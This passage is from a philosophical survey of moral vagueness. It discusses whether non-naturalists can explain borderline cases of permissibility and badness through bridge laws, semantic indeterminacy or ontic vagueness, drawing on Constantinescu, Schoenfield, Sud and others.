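His main example concerns Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised his family that he won't work this weekend. On Saturday morning a patient, Ben, rings in great distress and hints that he may harm himself. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend an hour with him. Spending eight hours would clearly be impermissible, since Abe made a promise, other therapists could take over, and Ben should not come to depend on him. Abe stays for two hours, which is meant to be a borderline case of a permissible act. A non-naturalist must say either that permissibility itself is vague (Horn 1) or that it is sharp and the vagueness comes from somewhere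 else (Horn 2).

### Horn 1: vague moral properties

Stewart Shapiro offers one way to make sense of vague properties. He thinks that competent speakers' practice with a word determines which property it stands for. In the cases this practice leaves open, speakers may decide either way. If permissibility were like this, the status of Abe's two hours would depend partly on what speakers decide, contrary to Objectivism. Shapiro replies that speakers' decisions matter only in borderline cases, and that other factors settle the clear ones.

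Constantinescu thinks that a non-naturalist who accepts this much mind-dependence has trouble explaining Supervenience. He pictures permissibility as a cloud of instances, each the permissibility of a particular act. Natural facts about the act constitute the instances at the core of the cloud, and facts about speakers help to constitute those at its edge. But an act can be clearly permissible compared with some alternatives and borderline compared with others, so facts about speakers would help to constitute the same instance in one context but not in another. Following Michael Ridge, Constantinescu holds that constitution can explain supervenience only if the same natural facts always constitute the same moral instance.

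This step is weak. Facts about speakers are natural facts too, so two situations that match in every natural respect also match in what speakers do and decide. Supervenience is therefore not threatened, though Shafer-Landau's explanation of it may be. Also, the word "permissible" may stand for slightly different properties in different conversations, in which case no instance changes its constituents. The conflict with Objectivism is more serious, but only for people who accept Shapiro's view of properties.

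Most non-naturalists would rather say that the world itself makes permissibility vague. To explain this view, Constantinescu adapts an account by Gideon Rosen and Nicholas Smith, who compare being blue with being one exact shade of blue. An object can be a borderline case of an exact shade only if the object itself is vague, whereas blue covers a range of shades. Some properties, such as being taller than 186 centimetres, cover a range with exact limits, so Constantinescu adds that a vague property covers a range without determinate limits. He infers that every vague property is equivalent to a long disjunction of sharp ones, just as being blue is equivalent to being this shade or that shade or another.

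If the sharp properties are natural, then permissibility begins to look reducible, contrary to Non-reductivism. Such a disjunction may also not be a real property. David Armstrong thought it laughable that something that is P but not Q should thereby resemble, in some respect, something that is Q but not P. Shades of blue at least resemble one another, but broken promises, injuries and lies seem to have little in common apart from being impermissible. A naturalist can reply that a property with such varied instances is still real if it helps to explain what people do, but Constantinescu thinks non-naturalists cannot use this reply.

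Very little of this depends on vagueness. If we are generous about what counts as a natural property, supervenience alone implies that every moral property is necessarily equivalent to some disjunction of natural ones. Non-naturalists have long answered that two properties can be necessarily equivalent and still distinct. Vagueness even makes the reduction harder, because it leaves unsettled which disjunction is the right one. Constantinescu also concedes that a reply he owes to David Copp is "rather effective". On this reply, the sharp properties in the disjunction may themselves be non-natural. But then the basic moral properties are all sharp, and the non-naturalist has moved to Horn 2.

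### Horn 2: sharp moral properties

It is hard to say what a perfectly specific moral property would be, because we have no words for such properties. The best we can do is something like "courageous in exactly the way Carrie was when she saved the baby from drowning". If Dana defends a friend against attackers, her courage resembles Carrie's. The natural facts of the two cases are very different, so the resemblance must be moral, and we seem able to describe it only by saying that both acts were courageous. Constantinescu concludes that the general property is more basic than the specific ones, and the general property is vague. He admits that this argument deals quickly with a large topic. Someone might reply that the specific kinds of courage are related to courage as shades of blue are to blue, and that the resemblance needs no further explanation.

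Supervaluationists instead hold that "permissible" is indeterminate between many sharp properties, some of which Abe's two hours have and some of which they lack. If all of these are robust non-natural properties, the world contains a vast number of almost identical permissibilities, and Constantinescu asks why it should. So far this is only a demand for an explanation, since there are similarly many properties around baldness and they trouble nobody. But nobody thinks that baldness is intrinsically reason-giving. If only one of the permissibilities gives Abe reasons, it is natural to think that "permissible" has referred to that one all along. If they all do, his reasons conflict whenever an act has some of these properties and lacks others. Miriam Schoenfield argues that robust realists should attribute moral vagueness to the world rather than to language.

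That leaves the epistemic account, on which permissibility has an exact boundary that nobody can find. Suppose that Abe may stay for four hours but not a nanosecond longer. On Williamson's view, Abe cannot know this, because knowledge requires a margin for error and he cannot tell the last permissible nanosecond from the first impermissible one. Constantinescu's objection is about justification, not just about whether such facts can guide action, since people often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. He proposes that something is a reason for a person to act only if it can feature in a justification that the person could come to know, given the best possible powers of reasoning. Parfit and Shafer-Landau make similar claims. But better reasoning would not remove the margin for error. So either the boundary gives Abe no reason to leave, contrary to Rationalism, or it gives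 him a reason that could never justify anything to anyone.

A non-naturalist can avoid the problem by weakening Rationalism slightly. Abe's reasons for leaving are his promise, his family's disappointment and the risk that Ben will come to depend on him, and he knows all of them. The fact that staying longer would be wrong may just be the fact that such reasons have become decisive. If so, that fact isn't a further reason, and Abe can know each of his reasons without knowing exactly when they become decisive.

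Another reply is that ideal reasoners could know the boundary because they would have perfect moral intuition. Constantinescu answers with the story of Mia, who wakes up with this intuition. She praises Abe if he leaves a nanosecond before the boundary and scolds him if he leaves a nanosecond after it. Something has clearly gone wrong if so small a difference changes her response so much. Matthew Kramer thinks that sharp boundaries would make morality unfair for this sort of reason, and Constantinescu turns the complaint into a claim about supervenience. He says that if one family of properties supervenes on another, two things cannot differ greatly in the first without differing greatly in the second; a pencil, for example, doesn't turn from long to short by losing a nanometre.

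This seems to be the least convincing argument in the dilemma. Supervenience as philosophers usually define it includes no such requirement, and many supervening properties would violate it. For example, who wins an election supervenes on the votes, and a single vote can decide it. Nor does a nanosecond need to make a *great* moral difference to Abe. If he stays a nanosecond too long, he acts wrongly, but only slightly, and Mia should blame him about as much as one blames someone for being a nanosecond late. John Hawthorne, who defends sharp boundaries, could say this, but so could others. Constantinescu himself allows that non-naturalists may be able to overcome the difficulties. On balance, the dilemma shows that they have to make choices about vagueness that naturalists can avoid.

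### What a bridge law can carry across

Bridge-law non-naturalists can give a different answer on Horn 1 by appealing to laws, which the dilemma hardly mentions. If the law connecting suffering with badness is two-way and determinate, then badness has borderline cases wherever suffering does. This explanation extends the usual non-naturalist account of supervenience from clear cases to borderline ones. It does not require speakers' decisions to constitute any moral facts, so it is compatible with Objectivism, and it does not require badness to be identical to a disjunction of sharp properties.

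It works only if suffering is vague in the world itself. On a semantic account, Dougherty's question remains of why loose conventions for one word should affect another. A moral law cannot explain this, because it has no influence on how people use words. On an epistemic account, "suffering" would have stood for a slightly different property if people had used the word a little differently. It would then be remarkable luck that our actual usage picked out exactly the property in the law.

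Abe's case raises a further difficulty, because it is hard to identify a vague natural property in it. The length of his visit is exact, it is clear what he promised, and we can describe Ben's state in as much detail as we like. Abe may stay for as long as Ben needs him enough to justify breaking the promise, but "enough to justify" is already normative. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* makes a similar point about a communal jar of 5,000 pennies. It isn't wrong to take one or two, it is wrong to take 3,000, and there are borderline cases in between. How many pennies count as "few" in this setting depends on how many it is acceptable to take, much as what counts as "a few pinches of salt" depends on how salty the cake ought to taste. This counts against the reply that "few" is the only vague word here and that the vagueness of "wrong" comes from it.

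A bridge law linking suffering to badness can explain why badness is vague, since suffering is itself vague, but it cannot explain all moral vagueness this way. When the vagueness lies in how reasons weigh against each other, it has no source in a vague natural property. The non-naturalist must then either accept that some vagueness originates in the normative itself or say that the weighing has a sharp result that nobody can know.

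### Attitudes and statutes

Expressivists might seem to have an easier time explaining vagueness. They think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about moral properties, so they have no second property whose borderline cases need explaining. Constantinescu suggests that they could explain vagueness through ambivalence. In a hard case we often feel pulled in both directions, and we think badly of people who would settle it by decree. The vagueness of moral properties might simply reflect these attitudes.

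*The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues, on the contrary, that expressivists do worse than their opponents. Tom watches Jessica take one penny from the jar on Monday, a borderline number on Tuesday and 3,000 on Wednesday. On the version of expressivism the paper discusses, to judge an act wrong is to approve of being angry about it. Tom approves of anger about Wednesday and of its absence on Monday. If he weakly approves of anger about Tuesday, that could mean either that he is unsure whether Jessica acted wrongly or that he thinks she committed a minor wrong. An expressivist might distinguish the two by treating the strength of Tom's approval as his confidence, and the intensity of the anger he approves of as how serious he thinks the wrong is. But suppose that a demon will kill your dog unless you approve of being angry when people break promises. You now have excellent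 reason to approve strongly, but no more reason than before to be confident that breaking promises is wrong. Expressivists can reply that they mean a different kind of approval, but they then have to say which kind.

Perhaps Tom's attitude is instead one of finding the matter indeterminate. The paper considers two candidates for this attitude, indifference and rejecting both answers. Indifference is a poor fit for borderline cases in the ethics of abortion. Rejection suits the sentence "this sentence is not true", where neither answer is attractive, but in borderline cases both answers are. This is a good objection to rejection, but it doesn't apply to ambivalence, which is a pull towards both answers. The trouble with ambivalence is that expressivists usually explain why "wrong" and "not wrong" are inconsistent by saying that the corresponding attitudes clash. They would have to explain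 how Tom can reasonably feel the pull of both without being inconsistent.

In the law, people can do something about vagueness. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott 1997) begins with an Ontario regulation that forbade catching bullfrogs with a tibia shorter than five centimetres. The drafters may have chosen a number to avoid words like "large", but borderline cases remained, since a curved tibia could measure four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. A court can settle such a case, and Endicott thinks that resolving disputes the law leaves open is an important duty of judges in its own right.

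Lawmakers may want to leave a question open. Scott Soames imagines a judge who has to decide whether "No vehicles in the park" applies to skateboards. She can allow them if the rule was meant to reduce pollution, and exclude them if it was meant to prevent overcrowding. Soames thinks an epistemic account of vagueness cannot explain why it is useful to delegate the question to her. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that it can, because the lawmakers' purposes may help determine what "vehicle" covers.

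If Objectivism is true, no legislature had a purpose in making the principle about suffering, and no judge can settle its borderline cases. A clinic may rule that suffering begins at ache 250, but that only changes what its staff mean by the word. In Silk's example, if we called tails "legs", the words "horses have one leg" would express a truth, but horses would have as many legs as they have now. Constantinescu similarly observes that the law may allow people to watch pornography from the age of eighteen, but nobody thinks that what would harm someone a second before midnight becomes harmless a second later. Lawyers can often explain a statute's vagueness as something its makers left unsettled, but non-naturalists cannot explain the vagueness of a moral principle that way.

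### If principles explain nothing

Perhaps this matters less if moral principles do no explanatory work. Berker defends this view in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles* by considering two readings of principles such as the one about promises. The principle might be that, necessarily, breaking a promise fully *makes* an act wrong, other things being equal. But then the broken promise is enough by itself, and the principle is redundant as a further ground. Or the principle might be only that, necessarily, any act that breaks a promise is wrong, other things being equal. A connection like that doesn't explain anything. We can't explain why a ball is red by pointing out that it is red and round and that, necessarily, whatever is red and round is red.

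Enoch's distinction between normative and metaphysical grounding offers a way out. Breaking the promise could be the full normative ground of the wrongness, while the principle is still needed for a full metaphysical ground. Berker replies that if the two kinds of grounding are unrelated, it is a mystery why a principle about one should contribute to the other. The obvious way to connect them is to say that normative grounding is metaphysical grounding with a principle left unmentioned. But then the principle, once spelled out, includes itself among the grounds, and he thinks no fact can have that structure. He makes much the same circularity objection to treating "it is a moral law that" as a basic notion, which is close to Rosen's approach.

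If Berker is right, explanation starts with particular cases, and a principle that only summarizes them can be vague without undermining the explanation of any case. The exact character of Mara's ache might make her deadline bad, whether or not the ache counts as suffering, which would remove the missing-ground problem.

This does not remove the conflict between borderline suffering, sharp badness and a determinate two-way law, because the proof requires only that the law be true, not that it explain anything. It also creates a new sorites. Ache 1,000 makes a deadline bad and ache 0 does not, but it is just as hard to believe that there is a last ache that does.

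The problem may be worse for non-naturalists. Berker points out that they can do without explanatory principles if they take certain particular facts as basic, for example that what agony is like is a reason to avoid it. That is plausible for agony, but it is presumably borderline whether what ache 300 is like is a reason to avoid it. This vagueness cannot come from the word "suffering", which doesn't appear in the basic fact, or from the ache, which has the exact character it has. So either the reason relation itself is vague, or there is a sharp line between the aches that give us reasons and those that don't, with no principle to explain why it falls where it does.

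## Does the vagueness lie in our words or in the normative facts?

Most philosophers think that baldness has borderline cases because of how we use the word "bald". Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, says it is natural to expect the same explanation to work for "wrong".

Applied to the principle about suffering, the treatment goes as follows. The word "suffering" has 201 exact candidate meanings, one for each admissible line from ache 200 to ache 400. For any number *k* in that range, let Sₖ be the property of causing an ache numbered *k* or higher, and let Lₖ be this claim:

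It is normatively necessary that whatever is Sₖ is bad.

The vagueness lies entirely in the sentence "Whatever causes suffering is bad." Each of the 201 claims Lₖ is exact, but it is indeterminate which of them we express with that sentence.

To see which of these claims is the law, suppose that "bad" stands for a single property and that badness begins at ache 300. The hundred claims from L₂₀₀ to L₂₉₉ are false, because each implies that the causes of some aches below 300 are bad. L₃₀₀ is true, and so are the hundred claims from L₃₀₁ to L₄₀₀, because they follow from it. So the basic law is presumably L₃₀₀, and our sentence is indeterminate between this law, a hundred of its consequences and a hundred falsehoods. There would be an exact law about what is bad, but the word "suffering" would be too vague to state it.

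To avoid this result, we could say that "bad" is indeterminate too. There would then be 201 exact properties, from Bad₂₀₀ to Bad₄₀₀, with a separate law linking each Sₖ to the matching Badₖ. The sentence "whatever causes suffering is bad" would be true however we made its words exact, as long as we always paired Sₖ with Badₖ. Constantinescu has already asked why the world should contain so many nearly identical moral properties. Miriam Schoenfield objects that moral words cannot be indeterminate in the way that "bald" is.

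### Schoenfield's argument

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if robust moral realism is true and there is any moral vagueness, then that vagueness is ontic. By robust realism she means the view that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, regardless of how we think about it. Rosen's moral laws are not metaphysically necessary, but Schoenfield's argument against semantic accounts relies only on the claim about deep structure, so it also applies to Rosen's view.

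She defines "ontic" with a test borrowed from Elizabeth Barnes. Vagueness is ontic if it would remain even for omniscient speakers of a perfect language. A perfect language has exactly the predicates needed to describe completely and accurately how things are fundamentally. If moral properties are fundamental, a perfect language has words for them.

Schoenfield focuses on the word "permissible" and gives three sorites series for it. In the first, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to make the difference. In the second, Cheryl wants an abortion because the pregnancy would make her and her partner miss a holiday with friends. She may have one for this reason after one day but not after nine months. In the third, it is wrong to cut off one person's arm to save one other life but permissible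 to do it to save a billion lives, and it is unclear where in between it becomes permissible. Readers may disagree with some of these verdicts, but most moral theories will produce a series of this kind somewhere. The two exceptions she mentions are a utilitarianism that always requires the most pleasure, provided it is never vague which outcome contains the most, and a theory that ranks acts as better or worse without calling any of them permissible.

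Borderline cases of permissibility bother us in a way that other borderline cases do not. The apple Kidd's Orange Red is a borderline case of red. Someone who has seen it and measured the light it reflects will not lie awake wondering whether it is *really* red, since the only thing left to find out is how people use a word. But Cheryl might well lie awake wondering whether her act is really permissible.

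Schoenfield divides semantic accounts into two kinds by asking about a community called Liberal. Its members speak as we do, except that they confidently call it permissible to look away from a child for 50 seconds in a case like Darryl's, which we confidently call impermissible. On a *shifty* view, a father in Liberal who says "a 50-second diversion is permissible" is right, because small changes in how a community applies "permissible" change what the word stands for. On a *rigid* view he is wrong, because the word stands for the same thing in both communities. "Red" and "bald" seem to be shifty. If a community used "bald" a little more freely than we do, its word would be true of a few more people.

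A realist can accept what the shifty view literally says. The father in Liberal does something impermissible, just as Darryl would. But the father doesn't say that it is permissible in our sense, because his word "permissible" stands for a slightly different property.

### The linguistic anthropologist

Schoenfield objects that the shifty view makes nonsense of moral deliberation. In her example, Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how people in their community use the word "permissible". The couple are expert philosophers of language, and they work out that the abortion counts as permissible on every way of making the word exact that fits the data. They are relieved, because they now know that it is permissible.

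Nobody would mind using survey data about a word to settle a question about baldness, but such data seem to be the wrong sort of thing to settle Cheryl's question, especially if moral facts do not depend on us. The objection is that the folders are supposed to settle the matter as a dictionary would. This is compatible with treating other people's opinions as evidence, and perhaps Cheryl should give some weight to what her neighbours think. The objection also does not depend on reading the shifty view as saying that the abortion is permissible *because* people talk in a certain way, which the view does not say.

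Schoenfield argues that other views don't face this problem. On any view, if Cheryl learns what "permissible" stands for and that the abortion has that property, she learns that the abortion is permissible. But Schoenfield says that on other views she could not learn what the word stands for from usage alone. She would also need to know some moral facts, so her visitor would have to be a moral philosopher, and it isn't strange that a moral philosopher might help.

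Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, credits Abasnezhad with noticing that the story relies on the assumption that we can always determine whether a word applies to something by collecting linguistic data. On a semantic account, that is false of borderline cases, which are the cases that usage leaves open. This is a fair point, but Cheryl doesn't know in advance whether her case is borderline. In the story, she learns from a survey that it is determinately permissible to have the abortion, which is odd even if surveys can't settle borderline cases.

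Wen then defends a shifty account, using Gareth Evans's theory of how names come to change their bearers. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland but came to name the island through a misunderstanding, allegedly Marco Polo's. On Evans's theory, speakers associate a name with a stock of descriptions, and the name refers to whatever matches the dominant ones. Once enough people had added "is an island" to the stock, the name's reference shifted. Similarly, people who call abortion at 150 days permissible add a description to the stock for "permissible", and in time this may change what the word stands for. But they do not control the outcome, any more than people who contribute to global warming control the temperature. So usage only partly determines what a moral word applies to.

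It is hard to see how this helps, because Cheryl only needs to find out what the word stands for, not control it. Suppose usage is only part of what fixes the reference of "permissible". If the rest is a matter of history, or of what caused people to say what they did, the anthropologist can bring folders on that too. If it includes facts about what is really permissible, the account has moved towards the rigid view. Wen concedes that robust realists will probably find the account hard to accept. It better suits a minimal realism, on which "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" amounts to no more than "genocide is wrong". Bridge-law non-naturalists need more than that, since they think moral facts have metaphysical grounds.

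### Can a rigid word be vague?

If "permissible" is rigid, something must keep its reference in place when people apply it differently. Realists usually appeal to one of two theories.

According to reference magnetism, what a word stands for depends partly on how we use it and partly on how fundamental the candidates are. Dougherty illustrates the theory with the word "orangutan". Many sets of animals fit our use of the word about equally well. If one of them is a real biological kind, the word stands for that set, even if nobody knows exactly where the kind ends. A robust realist can say that the word "permissible" stands for permissibility in the same way, both here and in Liberal.

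But if a single exact property attracts the word, then the word is exact. We might keep it vague by supposing that several exact properties are equally deep, an idea Schoenfield takes from Dougherty. We can label these properties P₃₀ to P₄₀, where the number is the longest permissible diversion in seconds. Can a community's usage narrow this range?

Suppose usage can narrow the range. One community firmly refuses to call diversions of more than 35 seconds permissible, and another firmly accepts everything up to 35 seconds. Then looking away for 33 seconds is a borderline case of "permissible" as the first community uses the word, and a clear case as the second uses it. The word is shifty again, and the anthropologist example applies again. Suppose instead that usage can't narrow the range. Then even if everyone agreed about every case without hesitation, the word would still be indeterminate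 between P₃₀ and P₄₀. It is hard to see how speakers of a perfect language could then make their word exact, so the vagueness looks ontic. Reference magnetism doesn't predict this result either. It is meant to draw a word from shallower properties to deeper ones, so it should have no effect when our usage already fits one of the deepest properties perfectly.

The other theory is conceptual role semantics, which Ralph Wedgwood has developed for moral words. On this theory, a moral word refers to whatever best suits its role in practical reasoning. The role of "better", for example, is that someone who accepts that it is better for her to do one thing than another goes on to prefer the first. "Better" refers to the relation that makes this step correct. That relation is the same in Liberal, even if people there disagree with us about which acts are better.

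It is vague how many lives an amputation must save to be better than letting people die. It may be unsettled which rules make up the role of "better", such as whether it should take account of what the person doesn't know, but settling this would not give us a cut-off in the amputation series. It must therefore be indeterminate which relation makes the rules correct. According to robust realists, moral relations are fundamental, so a perfect language will contain words for them. If those words stand for whatever makes the rules correct, then they are vague too. By Barnes's test, that is ontic vagueness. Schoenfield does not deny that it is *also* semantic, only that it is purely semantic.

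She considers one further way to explain rigidity. Delia Graff Fara and Agustín Rayo think the truth of a vague sentence depends largely on what we are using the word for. If I tell you that my neighbour is the tall one in the crowd, I have used "tall" successfully if you can pick her out. Two communities that use a word for the same purposes might then mean the same by it, even if they apply it a little differently. But this explanation works for "tall" because we rarely care about tallness for its own sake. People who ask whether an act is permissible often care about permissibility itself, and then there is no further purpose to fix where the line goes.

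### Sud's reply

Sud thinks that a rigid word can be vague for purely semantic reasons. He distinguishes two explanations of why a word's reference stays the same when usage changes. On the first, usage helps determine reference but is outweighed by something else, as in reference magnetism. Vagueness then comes from ties between candidate referents, and any small change in usage breaks the ties, so magnetism can't make a word both rigid and vague. On the second, how people apply the word to particular acts doesn't help determine its reference at all. Changes in how they apply it therefore can't break a tie, so the word can be both rigid and vague.

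His version of conceptual role semantics is of the second sort. "Wrong" stands for whatever property makes it most rational to go from "she did something wrong" to blaming her. Suppose two exact properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, differ only over whether one may cut off a bystander's arm to save five people. It is incredible that one of them determinately makes blame more rational than the other does. Either they tie, or it is indeterminate which does better because "blame" and "rational" are vague. In both cases "wrong" is vague. Since people in Liberal blame one another just as we do, their word has exactly the same candidates as ours.

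Sud has two answers to the argument that the vagueness would then reappear in a perfect language. First, Barnes's test should only consider languages in which it is settled what every word stands for. Suppose we introduce the words "elecuark" and "quarton" by stipulating that one stands for being an electron and the other for being a quark, without deciding which is which. Both words would stand for fundamental properties, and it would be indeterminate whether a given electron is an elecuark, but this doesn't make physics vague. Second, the words of a perfect language need not get their meaning from our practice of blaming people. They might belong to an artificial language that has separate words for wrong₁, wrong₂ and all the rest, and that nobody could speak. Assuming that a vague moral word in English must have a vague counterpart in the perfect language means assuming much of what Schoenfield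 wanted to prove.

This seems right as far as it goes, but Sud acknowledges that anyone who traces moral vagueness to language has to believe in a great many exact moral properties. These might all be fundamental, in which case a bridge-law non-naturalist needs a basic law for each. Or they might all derive from a few fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered yet, much as the many exact properties near baldness derive from facts about hair. Neither option is very attractive. Suppose a philosopher rejects undiscovered moral properties, and thinks that a perfect language must be one that people could speak and that speakers could never draw such fine distinctions. She should accept ontic vagueness after all, but as Sud says, her reason would have little to do with how people in Liberal talk.

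### Vagueness that comes in through "suffering"

Schoenfield's argument concerns "permissible", and most of her examples do not depend on a vague natural word. The diversions differ by seconds and the amputations by the number of lives saved, both exact quantities. The vagueness seems to come from weighing one consideration against another, as it did in Abe's case. Only the abortions might be borderline because a natural word, "person", is vague.

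"Suffering" isn't a moral word, at least on the reading that makes the principle substantive, and it can be shifty without absurdity. In an imagined community called Hardy, people reserve the word for worse aches than we do, so its admissible lines run from ache 350 to ache 500. An anthropologist who reported this would teach us something about their vocabulary but nothing about right and wrong.

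A two-way law creates a problem. Suppose that "a thing is bad if and only if it causes suffering" is determinately true both as we use the sentence and as they use it. Ache 420 is determinately suffering in our sense, so whatever causes it is determinately bad in our sense. But the ache is a borderline case of suffering in their sense, so whatever causes it is a borderline case of what they call "bad". The meaning of "bad" has therefore shifted along with that of "suffering". Mara's employer could then discover that her deadline was bad by reading a survey of how people use the word "suffering", which is no better than Cheryl's folders.

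If "bad" does not shift, the two-way sentence can be determinately true in at most one of the two communities, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that one were ours. A robust realist therefore cannot explain why badness is vague just by saying that "suffering" is vague. Sud's reply doesn't help, because on his account the candidates for "bad" would depend on which attitudes are rational, while the candidates for "suffering" depend on what people call suffering. Nothing ensures that the two ranges match or that the cutoffs move together.

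A one-way law causes less trouble. If badness begins at ache 150, "whatever causes suffering is bad" is true in both communities wherever we draw the line for suffering, and "bad" can keep applying to the same things. But then the vagueness of "suffering" has no effect on whether something is bad.

"Suffering" may be rigid in Schoenfield's sense rather than shifty. Sud thinks that "conscious" and "person" are plausibly rigid, although both have sorites series. If "suffering" is too, the people of Hardy are mistaken about ache 420 rather than speaking a slightly different language. Schoenfield's question then arises for the natural word itself, and a realist about suffering may have to decide whether suffering is vague in the world.

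### Vagueness in the world

Suppose Mara's deadline is a borderline case of badness because of how things are. According to Dougherty, Barnes and her co-author Robert Williams hold that in such a case there are two possible states of affairs, that the deadline was bad and that it was not, and it is unsettled which of them obtains. Dougherty sets such theories aside in his paper because he found no interesting consequences of them for metaethics.

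Schoenfield says nothing in favour of ontic vagueness either. Her argument is by elimination, and it also depends on her rejection of epistemic accounts. She grants that people who cannot accept ontic vagueness may prefer to give up robust realism or deny moral vagueness.

The best-known objection to vagueness in the world is a one-page argument about identity that Gareth Evans published in 1978. Suppose that, because of how the world is, it is indeterminate whether *a* is the same thing as *b*.

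1. Then *b* has the property of being something such that it is indeterminate whether *a* is that thing.
2. But *a* does not have this property, because it is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
3. If one thing has a property that another lacks, they are two things.
4. Therefore *a* is not *b*.

If the premises hold determinately, so does the conclusion, and then it wasn't indeterminate whether *a* was *b*. The argument doesn't rule out semantic vagueness, because its first step requires "*b*" to pick out a definite thing. When it is unsettled what a name stands for, we can't infer a claim about a particular thing from "it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*".

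Even if the argument is sound, a non-naturalist can accept it. She thinks it is indeterminate whether the deadline has the property of badness, but she need not think it is indeterminate whether badness is identical to anything. She can even use Evans's reasoning to show that, on the ontic view, badness is not identical to any of the exact properties in the range. Badness has borderline cases, and an exact property, such as causing an ache of 300 or worse, has none.

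A less technical objection to ontic vagueness appeals to simplicity. Sud (2018), in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, points out that some vagueness surely comes from language and that some states of affairs are surely exact. Other things being equal, we should prefer a theory on which all vagueness comes from language and all states of affairs are exact. This objection carries little weight with someone convinced that semantic accounts fail for moral words.

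### Can a fundamental law be vague?

It is one thing for a deadline to be borderline bad and another for a basic moral law to contain a vague term. If badness is fundamental, a perfect language has a word for it. It is much less clear that it has a word for suffering, because on many views suffering depends on more basic facts about the brain and nerves. The basic law would then have to link badness to some condition φ that we can state in exact terms:

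∀x(x is bad ↔ φ(x))

But if this law is determinate and φ is exact, then badness is exact too, because the earlier proof about two-way laws works in both directions. So if badness is vague in the world, either the natural side of the law contains something that is also vague in the world, or it is indeterminate what the law is.

Dualists about the mind might choose the former. They think that felt qualities such as pain are fundamental, so a perfect language would have words for them, and perhaps suffering is one of these qualities and is itself vague. The moral law could then mention suffering, and badness would be borderline exactly when suffering is. But dualists usually think that laws also link felt qualities to brain states. If such a law is two-way and determinate, and brain states are exact, then suffering is exact too. The dualist therefore faces the same problem in the law linking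 suffering to the brain, instead of in the moral law.

If the most basic natural facts are exact, it seems that anything vague in the world must come from an indeterminate law connecting those facts to higher-level ones. For example, it might be determinate that badness begins somewhere between ache 200 and ache 400, and that a single exact law fixes where, but indeterminate which of the candidates is that law. It would be as if gravity had a definite strength to ten decimal places but there were no fact about the eleventh.

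This is strange, but it has fewer bad consequences than one might expect. Supervenience holds whichever candidate is the law. The verdict about agony is also unaffected. Every candidate implies that whatever causes ache 1,000 is bad, so it is determinately bad even though it is not determinate which law makes it so, as with Mara's sister and her two failures. The real problem is that a bridge-law non-naturalist hoped to explain the vagueness of badness with a law, and she now has an unsettled law that nothing further explains.

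Sud discusses a similar set of candidates for a law about persons. Each equates being a person, on one exact reading of "person", with some exact condition of body and mind. He agrees that it is vague which candidate is the law, and notes that Theodore Sider allows that such laws might be vague. But Sud denies that any of the vagueness is in the world, and explains it by a theory about the word "fundamental".

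### Is it vague what is fundamental?

Sud develops this theory in response to a pattern of argument he finds throughout metaphysics. The arguments use David Lewis's notion of a "perfectly natural" property, which is one of the basic respects in which things really resemble each other, as having negative charge might be. This sense of "natural" is unrelated to the contrast between natural and normative properties, so a non-naturalist may well hold that badness is perfectly natural. Dougherty avoids the term in ethics to prevent confusion between the two senses.

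With badness as the example, the pattern consists of three claims that seem to be inconsistent:

1. There are things of which it is indeterminate whether they are bad.
2. Badness is perfectly natural.
3. There is no vagueness in the world itself.

Philosophers disagree about which of the three claims to reject. Schoenfield argues from claims 1 and 2 against claim 3. Others argue from claims 1 and 3 that a property such as being a person cannot be perfectly natural, or from claims 2 and 3 that it has no borderline cases.

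Sud takes claim 3 to mean that, for any object and any property, it is determinate whether the object has the property. Harry can still be borderline bald, because it may be indeterminate *which* exact property baldness is. Sud compares this with the number of planets. There might have been an even or an odd number of planets, but no particular number might have been even and might also have been odd.

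The three claims seem to conflict. If there is no vagueness in the world, then "bad" is vague because it is indeterminate which of a range of exact properties it stands for. If badness is perfectly natural, "bad" determinately stands for a perfectly natural property. Every property in the range could in principle be perfectly natural, but that would be extravagant, because each would have its own unexplained necessary connections with the physical facts and with all the others, and we do not need them all to account for the moral facts. So at most one property in the range is perfectly natural. It then seems that "bad" determinately stands for that one and isn't vague.

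Sud shows that this last step is a mistake. Many overlapping masses of rock, differing by a few stones at the edges, are candidates for being Mount Kilimanjaro. It is determinate that exactly one of them is a mountain, since there are not thousands of mountains there. It is also determinate that "Kilimanjaro" names a mountain. But it is vague which mass of rock it names, because it is vague which one is the mountain. Similarly, it could be vague which property in the range is the perfectly natural one.

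Sud thinks that this vagueness comes from the term "perfectly natural", though it might look like vagueness in the world at its deepest level. The term gets its meaning from its role in Lewis's theory. Perfectly natural properties are meant to account for resemblance, figure in the laws, and attract reference. If no single property fills this role best, the term is indeterminate, as Newton's "mass" turned out to be indeterminate between two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes. The term is also indeterminate if the description of the role is vague.

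Sud thinks that the description is vague. If badness is perfectly natural, then two bad things resemble each other because both are bad. But in a series of deadlines that runs from one that causes agony to others that cause milder and milder aches, it is unclear where this resemblance stops. Sud's own series runs from a clear case of a person to a clear case of a non-person, and he finds it more plausible that "resemble" is vague than that there is a determinate place where it stops applying. "Law" is vague too. For Lewis, the laws are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity against strength, and nobody has said exactly how to weigh the two.

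Sud argues that even if exactly one property in the range is perfectly natural, reference magnetism would make the word "bad" exact only if it were determinate which property that is. If this is vague, it is also vague which property the word stands for. Lewis accepted that it is vague how fit with usage trades off against naturalness, and he thought that reference would be moderately indeterminate as a result.

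Barnes thinks that indeterminacy about what is fundamental already counts as vagueness in the world. Sud replies that we have to separate this from the claim that indeterminacy is itself a fundamental feature of the world. He accepts only that it is indeterminate what is fundamental, and he thinks this can be a fact about our words, as it was with "mass". He does not mind if Barnes still calls it metaphysical vagueness.

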